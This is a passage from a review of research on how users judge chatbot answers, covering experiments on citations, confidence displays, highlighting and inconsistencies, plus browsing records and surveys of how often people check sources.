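The researchers also used a language model to judge whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim it was attached to. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, and Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between the two. But an answer with more irrelevant citations may also contain more claims, and people may have been voting for the extra content. The researchers describe their analysis as purely correlational.

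Users also tended to prefer answers that cited social media and disliked answers that cited Wikipedia. This may be reasonable, since many of their questions needed recent information or something more specific than an encyclopedia article.

Answers with more citations won more votes in this study, whereas Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The two results are compatible because a person looking at one answer has little reason to notice that it has five citations instead of three, but a person comparing two answers can see which has more. People may also vote for a heavily cited answer because it gives them more to read, without believing it more.

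### Six displays, shown to 5,151 people

*When Should I Trust This* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested both citations and confidence displays, using answers that were sometimes wrong. The participants were 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one question and one answer.

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
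|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Let the soil dry between waterings and keep the plant out of direct sun | Water every day and place in direct sun |
| How fast a 2 kg block accelerates when pushed with a force of 4 newtons, without friction | 2 metres per second squared | 8 metres per second squared |
| The usual starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug | 100 mg twice a day | 500 mg twice a day |

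The answer came with one of six displays:

- nothing extra
- a small label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons representing sources
- source icons with confident or doubtful wording, such as "Plant experts agree" or "Not many sources list these same instructions"

The researchers varied the confidence level independently of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, and also rated their trust in the chatbot's responses and their general impression of the chatbot.

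| What participants saw | Perceived accuracy (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.78 |
| Wrong answers | 3.63 |
| High-confidence displays | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence displays | 3.62 |

A confidence display unrelated to accuracy affected people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and each explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Even wrong answers scored well above the middle of the scale. People rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, whether the answers were right or wrong. In Kubsch's terms, the medical topic changed people's criterion for believing an answer without improving their sensitivity to whether it was right.

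The differences between the six displays were smaller still. Small confidence labels and source icons produced the most initial trust, and percentages the least. These comparisons need some care, because half the people in each confidence group saw a discouraging message, while the source icons alone never discouraged anyone. "30%" may also sound worse than "low confidence", which would lower the average for percentages.

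Participants also rated how well the chatbot helped them evaluate the answer's accuracy. Source icons with added wording scored highest at 3.50, compared with 3.34 for the speech bubble. But participants saw a screenshot, so they couldn't open any of the sources. The authority phrase "Plant experts agree" appeared with both the correct advice and the wrong advice to water a snake plant every day.

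The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again about trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The difference in trust between right and wrong answers grew from 0.08 standard deviations to 1.94, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the six displays.

The size of this effect isn't surprising, since we would expect people to stop trusting an answer after learning that it was wrong. But it suggests that people rely on confidence displays mainly when they have no better information, which is usually the case with a chatbot.

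Trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence displays and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that chatbots should err towards showing less confidence. But people who saw high confidence probably started out more trusting, which may explain some of the larger fall.

### What trust ratings leave out

Trust ratings alone can't show whether a display helps people, because a good display should raise trust in some answers and lower it in others. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that half of a chatbot's answers are right. A correct decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

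| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 80% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Display A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Display B | 80% | 30% | 55% | 75% |

A researcher who measured only average trust would choose display A, which increases trust but doesn't improve people's decisions, over display B, which reduces trust but improves their decisions.

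The result also depends on how often the chatbot is right. If 80% of its answers were right, people would make correct decisions 80% of the time with display A and 78% with display B. Display A would then be slightly better, unless accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it usually does with a drug dose.

A test of discrimination therefore has to include both right and wrong answers, and a group that sees no display. It should measure whether people act on the answers, and compare the display's effect on right answers with its effect on wrong ones. The display should be about as accurate as a real system could make it. The test also needs many different questions. Warren and colleagues had thousands of participants but only three questions, so their results might have been different if they had asked about another houseplant or drug.

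Their confidence displays were unrelated to accuracy (a likelihood ratio of 1), so they couldn't improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the results allow a rough estimate of the effect of accurate displays. Displayed confidence affected ratings of right and wrong answers about equally. If every right answer had a high-confidence display and every wrong one a low-confidence display, the gap in perceived accuracy would therefore roughly double, from 0.15 to 0.31 points. Discrimination would rise from about 0.55 to 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, assuming ratings follow a bell curve.

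That is a small gain from a display that is always right. People would probably pay more attention to it once they learned it was reliable, but these participants saw it once and had no way to find out.

### Sources and explanations when the answer may be wrong

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, came closer to properly testing whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions that most people can't answer from memory, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers had an explanation, some had links, some had both and some had neither. The explanations and links came from real chatbots. Participants could open the links but were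 not supposed to search elsewhere.

Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart. People felt more confident in their own answers with either explanations or links, so a questionnaire about confidence would not have shown this difference.

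A smaller 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues also found that explanations can mislead. As Yazan and colleagues describe it, people checked claims faster with ChatGPT's help than by reading Wikipedia passages, and were about as accurate overall. But ChatGPT's explanations made them less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong.

The benefit of links in the Theta experiment presumably came from people who opened them. Warren and colleagues, summarising the experiment, report that checking the sources helped people judge when they could rely on the answer, though some still accepted wrong answers. Theta was wrong half the time, and participants were allowed to check its answers only through the links. People who use a more accurate chatbot may benefit less, since they have fewer mistakes to catch and perhaps less reason to check.

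Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people each answer three questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. They rarely asked for sources until the researchers suggested it in a second round. Over both rounds, participants checked the sources for 11 wrong answers. They rejected seven of those answers and accepted four.

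In one successful case, the question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square had one grain and each square had twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the board's size wrong. The participant initially accepted the answer and noticed the mistake only after checking the sources. Reading the explanation more carefully might not have helped, because the arithmetic could be correct for a board of the wrong size.

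It also matters whether the linked page supports the claim. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park had people answer quiz questions with a chatbot whose citations were either relevant or unrelated to the answer. When people checked a citation, they adopted the answer 58% of the time if the citation was relevant and 16% of the time if it was unrelated. The experiment had only six participants, so these figures are very uncertain. Half the answers were right in each condition, so some of the answers that people rejected because of a bad citation were probably right.

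(The next section covers how often chatbots' citations support their claims.)

### Visible inconsistencies

Readers can sometimes find a mistake without opening a source, because the answer contradicts itself. In the observed sessions, ChatGPT told one participant that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, and also that each city had hosted them twice. Participants who noticed such contradictions often asked follow-up questions. One participant noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions.

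In the Theta experiment, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. People relied on those wrong answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none at all. The contradictions were realistic because they arose naturally when a chatbot wrote the explanations, but they occurred only on certain questions. Other features of those questions may partly explain the lower reliance.

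A contradiction in an explanation is good evidence of an error because the contradictory statements can't both be true. A consistent explanation is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. Nine of the 12 wrong answers (75%) had consistent explanations. Even if every right answer had one too, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.75, or about 1.33. For a chatbot that is right half the time, a consistent explanation would then raise the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 57%.

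Software could compare the statements in an answer, or several answers to the same question, and show readers where they conflict. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting inconsistencies, but they didn't test this. Such a display could also falsely reassure readers, because a model that has learned something wrong may repeat it consistently.

### Excerpts that open in place

Links help only if people open them, and most people don't open most links. An interface can reduce the effort by showing the relevant source passage next to the claim. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier 2026 experiment, also led by Greta Warren, in which people judged whether claims were true or false. Showing the evidence within the page, for example under a button that expanded it, could get people to engage more with the sources. Interviewees for the newer paper also preferred in-page evidence to pop-ups.

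Engaging more with sources should help people catch claims that the sources don't support. It may not help them notice that a source is unreliable, because someone who reads a passage inside the chat window has less reason to visit the page and find out who published it. A short excerpt can also leave out an important exception. For example, it could reassure readers by quoting "Paracetamol is suitable for most people" but omitting the next sentence, which is about liver disease.

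Under warranting theory, how the excerpt is produced also matters. If the chatbot writes out the passage itself, the excerpt comes from the same source as the answer and could contain the same mistake. Software that copies the passage directly from the page and links to its exact location would give the reader text that the chatbot could not have reworded.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

A confidence label applies to a whole answer, but answers often mix right and wrong claims. Highlighting can mark just the doubtful passages. If an interface highlighted only the claim about paracetamol, the woman with the bad back would know which of the answer's three claims to check first.

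Li and Aral tested colour-coding based on a feature that Google had offered in its chatbot. Green meant that a search had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or none. They marked claims orange if there was conflicting evidence online. Some answers had both colours and others only orange.

Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both orange and green. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence it shows is high or low, but nobody in the experiment saw green alone. If people saw the two versions about equally often, orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points, and the two colours together left it nearly unchanged.

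This may help explain why another experiment got the opposite result. Warren and colleagues cite research by Hyo Jin Do and others (2025) in which colour-coding passages by factuality made answers easier to check and increased trust. A display that also marks well-supported passages reassures readers as well as warning them, so its effect on average trust will depend on the balance between the two.

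People who saw highlighting spent about five seconds less on each page than people who saw plain answers. Li and Aral had removed the links from the highlighted answers, so people who noticed an orange passage had nothing to open and may have discounted it and moved on. An experiment that combined highlighting with links would be a fairer test of whether highlighting prompts checking.

Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson in which highlighting uncertain passages made people less likely to rely on wrong answers but also more likely to reject right ones. Hedges written into the text involve the same trade-off.

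The drawback should be smaller when people can check the highlighted passage and keep the rest of the answer. Experiments that ask people to accept or reject a single answer can't measure this benefit. A more realistic test would give people an answer with several claims and record which ones they checked, which they believed, and how long they took.

### What each display has been shown to do

In the table, "not measured" means that none of the experiments above measured the effect.

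| Display | Trust | Discrimination | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant links or citations | Small increase (Li and Aral) | Better, with more reliance on right answers and less on wrong ones (Kim and colleagues) | People checked about 10% of cited answers, including those with random citations (Ding and colleagues) |
| Broken or irrelevant links | Lower than for relevant ones when every link was random (Ding and colleagues), no detectable difference when one link was bad (Li and Aral) | Not measured | No detectable difference in time or clicks (Li and Aral) |
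| Confidence labels and percentages | High confidence raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points over low (Warren and colleagues) | Not measured for displays that match accuracy | Not measured |
| Explanations | People were more confident in their own answers (Kim and colleagues) | More reliance on both right and wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) | Fewer follow-up questions (Kim and colleagues) |
| Visible inconsistencies | Not measured | Less reliance on wrong answers, effect on right ones not measured (Kim and colleagues) | More follow-up questions among a few observed users (Kim and colleagues) |
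| Excerpts opened in place | Not measured | Not measured | More engagement with sources, in an experiment cited by Warren and colleagues |
| Highlighted passages | Lower when only doubtful passages had colour (Li and Aral) | Less reliance on wrong answers but more rejection of right ones, in an experiment cited by Warren and colleagues | Less time on the page, with no links to open (Li and Aral) |

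## Records and surveys of everyday chatbot use

In everyday use, people see whatever cues the chatbot's maker has chosen and can ignore all of them, whereas experimenters choose the cues themselves and often make sure that participants look at them. Researchers have studied everyday use through saved conversations, browsing data and surveys, each of which lacks some information that another provides.

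### Authority phrases and links

Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers from two collections, each paired with the user's next message. ShareChat holds publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the AI search engine Perplexity. WildChat holds ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to let researchers use them. In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained something a person could check and the user's reply engaged with it.

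Software that searched these answers for wording such as "research suggests" found authority phrases in 31.9% of them, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Whether an answer used an authority phrase was almost unrelated to whether it included a web address (the correlation was 0.03).

The 31.9% share is probably too high. When a person reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers, only about two thirds contained an authority phrase, a precision of 0.67. Applying that precision to the whole set lowers the share to about 21% and the ratio to 16 to 1. Because 20 answers is a small sample, Biswas and Lin also give a range of roughly 10 to 1 to 20 to 1. Nobody counted the phrases the software missed, and including them would raise the share.

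The figure for links is the less reliable of the two, because users may have seen many links that the records lost. Perplexity is known for citing web pages, yet only 0.5% of its recorded answers contain a web address. ShareChat's files keep some of Perplexity's sources in separate fields, but 39.8% of the Perplexity answers with citation-like wording had no surviving source. The files for ChatGPT and Gemini have no equivalent fields.

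Researchers who asked chatbots the questions themselves have sometimes found far more links. *Sources of Truth* (2026) collected 1,140 answers to mental health questions from ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Only 7.3% of all the answers, and 0.3% of Perplexity's, had no citations. But *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which used a much larger collection, found no citations in 95.8% of Perplexity's answers and 30.8% of ChatGPT's. The difference presumably comes from the questions and how the researchers accessed each system. Chatbots don't cite sources at a single rate, and a missing link may reflect how and what a chatbot was asked more than the answer itself.

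The number of links can be equally uninformative. For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked nine chatbots 30 questions in July 2025, repeating each question five times. Claude gave exactly ten references every time.

### Whether citations support the claims

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. *BizSage* (2026), which tests AI systems that write research reports, cites earlier studies in which language models working alone invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. In its own tests, the paper's system invented none of its 894 references, and two rival systems invented five and two. But about 40% of the genuine references from one of those rivals came from unrelated fields, which a reader would miss by checking only that each source existed.

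*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a test that compares each claim with the page it cites. The page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that writes long reports from web searches, and for 94% of those from Claude with search. OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025, so newer systems may do better.

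Even at the higher figure of 94% per citation, the chance that all ten citations in a long answer support their claims is about 54% (0.94¹⁰), if each is independent of the others. At 78%, it is about 8%. Failures probably cluster in certain answers, which would make answers with no failed citations more common than this. The woman who takes lisinopril needs only one sound citation, the one for the claim she is about to act on, and that one is more likely than not to be sound.

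These percentages also leave out claims with no citation. A chatbot could score well by citing sources only for its safest statements.

Citing sources more often doesn't seem to make a chatbot more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots that were told to cite their sources when answering questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but ranked third in accuracy, at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. The correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, which could easily be chance, though six chatbots are too few to rule out a strong link. The comparison also doesn't show whether a given chatbot's cited answers are right more often than its uncited ones, which would matter more to its users.

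Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Fletcher and Verckist in which journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of AI-generated answers. Poor sourcing was a frequent problem.

### How often people open the sources

In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) counted how often people went from ChatGPT or Google to an outside website, using browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) did something similar for Google's AI summaries, using the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Two smaller sources cover more specialised use. Ouyang and Narechania watched 12 students, and *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analysed logs from AI tools for researchers.

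| Setting | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Shi and colleagues) | Sessions with a visit to an outside site | 5.4% |
| Google search (Shi and colleagues) | Queries with a visit to an outside site | 31.1% |
| Google's AI summaries (Pew Research Center) | Page visits with a click on a link in the summary | 1% |
| Students judging ChatGPT's answers (Ouyang and Narechania) | Clicks on references | About 12% |
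| AI tool for finding papers (*Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*) | Reports with a click on a link | At least 15% |

The students' figure is perhaps the most informative, although the group was small, because their task was to judge whether the answers were accurate. This gave them more reason than usual to open the references. They rarely did so with any of the nine chatbots, but their satisfaction with the answers mostly averaged above 4 out of 5.

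The comparison between ChatGPT and Google needs care because search results usually require a click to be useful, whereas a chatbot's answer doesn't. Many ChatGPT sessions also involved no web search and may have offered nothing to click. When Shi and colleagues compared the same households in the same weeks, the gap was still 29 percentage points, but they couldn't see what people had asked.

They found that 74.4% of households using ChatGPT never visited a site from it in ten months, compared with 9.6% of those using Google. Much of that difference arises because households used ChatGPT far less, averaging about seven sessions each, compared with about 211 queries for Google households. If each session had a 5.4% chance of leading to a visit, about two thirds of households with seven sessions would have made no visits.

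Pew's 1% figure probably leaves out some clicks on links in the summaries, because the analysis matched at most three links per summary and 88% of summaries had three or more. People also clicked ordinary search results less often when a summary appeared (8% of visits) than when it didn't (15%). The summaries may have satisfied them, but the two sets of searches also differed. Google produced summaries for 53% of searches with ten or more words and only 8% of those with one or two, and people who type a single word are often trying to reach a particular site.

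Clicking a link is weak evidence that someone is checking the report. In the logs from the research tools, people clicked links in 5.5% of the reports that a language model rated high quality and 3.8% of those it rated low quality. If people clicked mainly out of suspicion, they should have clicked more often in the low-quality reports. Researchers probably click because they want to read the paper.

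### How users reply

People can also question an answer within the conversation. Biswas and Lin sorted users' replies into three kinds. Suppose that the woman with the bad back has just read that she should avoid ibuprofen:

- Accepting: "How much paracetamol can I take?"
- Checking: "What's your source for that?"
- Challenging: "My pharmacist told me ibuprofen was fine."

A reply that both checks and challenges counts as challenging. A language model sorted the replies, and one person then reviewed 200 of each kind without seeing the model's labels. The reviewer agreed with 81% of the accepting labels, 89% of the checking ones and 92% of the challenging ones. No second person reviewed the same replies, so it isn't clear how consistently people would sort them.

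Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers, which Biswas and Lin call scrutiny. That is much higher than the click rates, but it doesn't measure how often users verified answers. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its invented court cases were real would count as checking, though ChatGPT gave him another false answer. A user who accepted an answer could also have looked it up before replying. The study leaves out answers that got no reply, including the last one in many conversations, after which the user may have looked something up or acted on the answer.

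Users replied in much the same way whether or not an answer contained wording that expressed uncertainty. After adjustment for topic, length, model and other factors, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high when an answer contained such wording, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.04 times as high. In conversations that began with a search for information, these answers were followed by checking 0.74 percentage points more often.

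This difference is far smaller than in the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, where people searched the internet noticeably more when answers contained first-person hedges. The records don't include internet searches, which may explain much of the gap. The hedges also differed, since those in the experiment put "I'm not sure, but" at the start of an answer, while Biswas and Lin's software flagged milder wording such as "may be" anywhere in it. The software flagged uncertainty wording in 62% of Grok's answers, and people may stop noticing hedges that appear in most of what they read.

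Users scrutinized answers with web addresses considerably more. In a version of the analysis that adjusted for the platform but not the exact model, checking was 1.73 times as common relative to accepting with links as without, and challenging was 1.86 times as common. Links seem unlikely to make people dispute answers. A chatbot may be more likely to give a link when the subject is contentious or the user has already asked for a source. These records show correlations, and only an experiment could show whether adding a link changes what people do.

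Overall, the features of an answer predicted the reply poorly. They scored 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5, compared with 0.59 for the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation.

Some conversations contained far more scrutiny than others. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had scrutiny in more than 70% of exchanges. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the one before, but this difference almost disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation. It seems that certain users question answers throughout a conversation, or that certain subjects lead them to. This fits the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where checking depended more on the person than on the answer.

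Among conversations about technical help, 14.0% fell in the most sceptical tenth, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. One likely reason is that users see code fail and come back to complain, whereas they may never find out that advice about painkillers was wrong.

Users also seem to question finished-looking work less. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared conversations in which its chatbot Claude produced a document, code, an interactive tool or similar work with those in which it didn't. Users gave more detailed instructions when Claude produced such work, but the share who checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower and the share who questioned Claude's reasoning was 3.1 points lower. The Decoder reports that the analysis covered nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026 and interprets the result as evidence that polish discourages checking. That may be true, but users can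 also test code by running it, which the conversation wouldn't show.

### What users say they do

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Of these, 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 said they sometimes did.

The most common checks were looking up more information online, reviewing the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had said online. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were among the least common. Stated confidence has matched accuracy poorly in tests, so users lose little by not asking. Still, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice.

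Their main reasons for checking were to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) and to confirm them before passing them on (52.2%). Only 38.9% said they checked because a subject was important or high stakes, though that is arguably the best reason.

Almost all users (95.4%) were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, although readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues did little better than guessing on unfamiliar subjects. Most users (81%) had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the past month, but that figure doesn't account for mistakes they didn't notice.

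### What "85% confident" means to users

The survey could not show what people would make of a confidence rating if they got one. Warren and colleagues explored this in hour-long interviews with eight chatbot users, aged 16 to 29, who looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Their readings of a figure like "85% confident" differed in ways that would matter to the woman with the bad back:

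- **The answer has an 85% chance of being right.** She would want to check it before taking anything.
- **85% of the answer is accurate.** She would expect a mistake somewhere and would need to find out where.
- **85% of the answer comes from the cited source.** The figure would tell her nothing about whether the source is right.
- **The chatbot has already checked.** She would see no reason to check again.

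One interviewee took a chatbot's high confidence to mean that it had checked its answer, saying "you double-checked, you verified". Several people switched between interpretations of confidence during a single interview, apparently without noticing. Most still preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact, but a percentage is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what it measures.

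Links led to a similar misunderstanding. One interviewee said that a link makes it seem as if the chatbot "went in and did research", though they had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Others admitted that they would skip the sources when in a hurry. They favoured having an excerpt from the source attached to the claim it supported, since that would save effort and expose made-up information. Eight young people can't represent chatbot users in general, but their answers show that people can draw opposite conclusions from the same percentage.

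### Why people report more checking than the records show

The survey and the browsing records could both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. Someone who gets 50 answers a month and has a 5% chance of checking each one would have a 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, chance of checking none of them. In a group of such people, about 92% could truthfully say that they had sometimes checked that month, even though 95% of the answers went unchecked. The survey also asked about seven ways of checking, so someone who used only one of them, and only rarely, would apparently count among the 94.7%.

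The records also omit separate web searches, which people say are the method they use most. If someone searches for "lisinopril ibuprofen" in a new tab, the search doesn't appear in the saved conversation, and Shi and colleagues would not have counted it as a visit from ChatGPT. They found that households made about nine more conventional web searches a week during their first four weeks of regular ChatGPT use. Some of these may have been checks, though a new job or project could have increased both searching and ChatGPT use. By weeks 20 to 30, searches had fallen by about 39% from their earlier level, perhaps partly because ChatGPT was answering questions that people used to type into Google.

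Many chatbot answers, such as a politer version of an email, don't need to be checked against a source. In the survey, 38.6% of people had used a chatbot for writing or editing in the past month, and 35.2% had used one for ideas.

Some of the gap probably exists because people exaggerate how much they check. Metzger and Flanagin found a similar mismatch for websites. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, about a third of the participants opened no ordinary web page for any of the six questions, whereas only 3.9% of people in the survey said they never checked. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because six questions give people fewer chances to check than months of everyday use. To measure the exaggeration, researchers would have to ask people how much they check and then record the same people's browsing.

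A low average rate of opening sources would matter less if people opened them for the answers most worth checking, such as one about ibuprofen. Shi and colleagues couldn't see the questions, but they could see which other sites people visited within 15 minutes of a ChatGPT session. People followed links from ChatGPT most often when they were also browsing technical sites (13.6% of sessions) or academic ones (12.9%). Rates were among the lowest for people browsing reference sites, but they may have been using those sites to check the answers, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean they were careless about facts.
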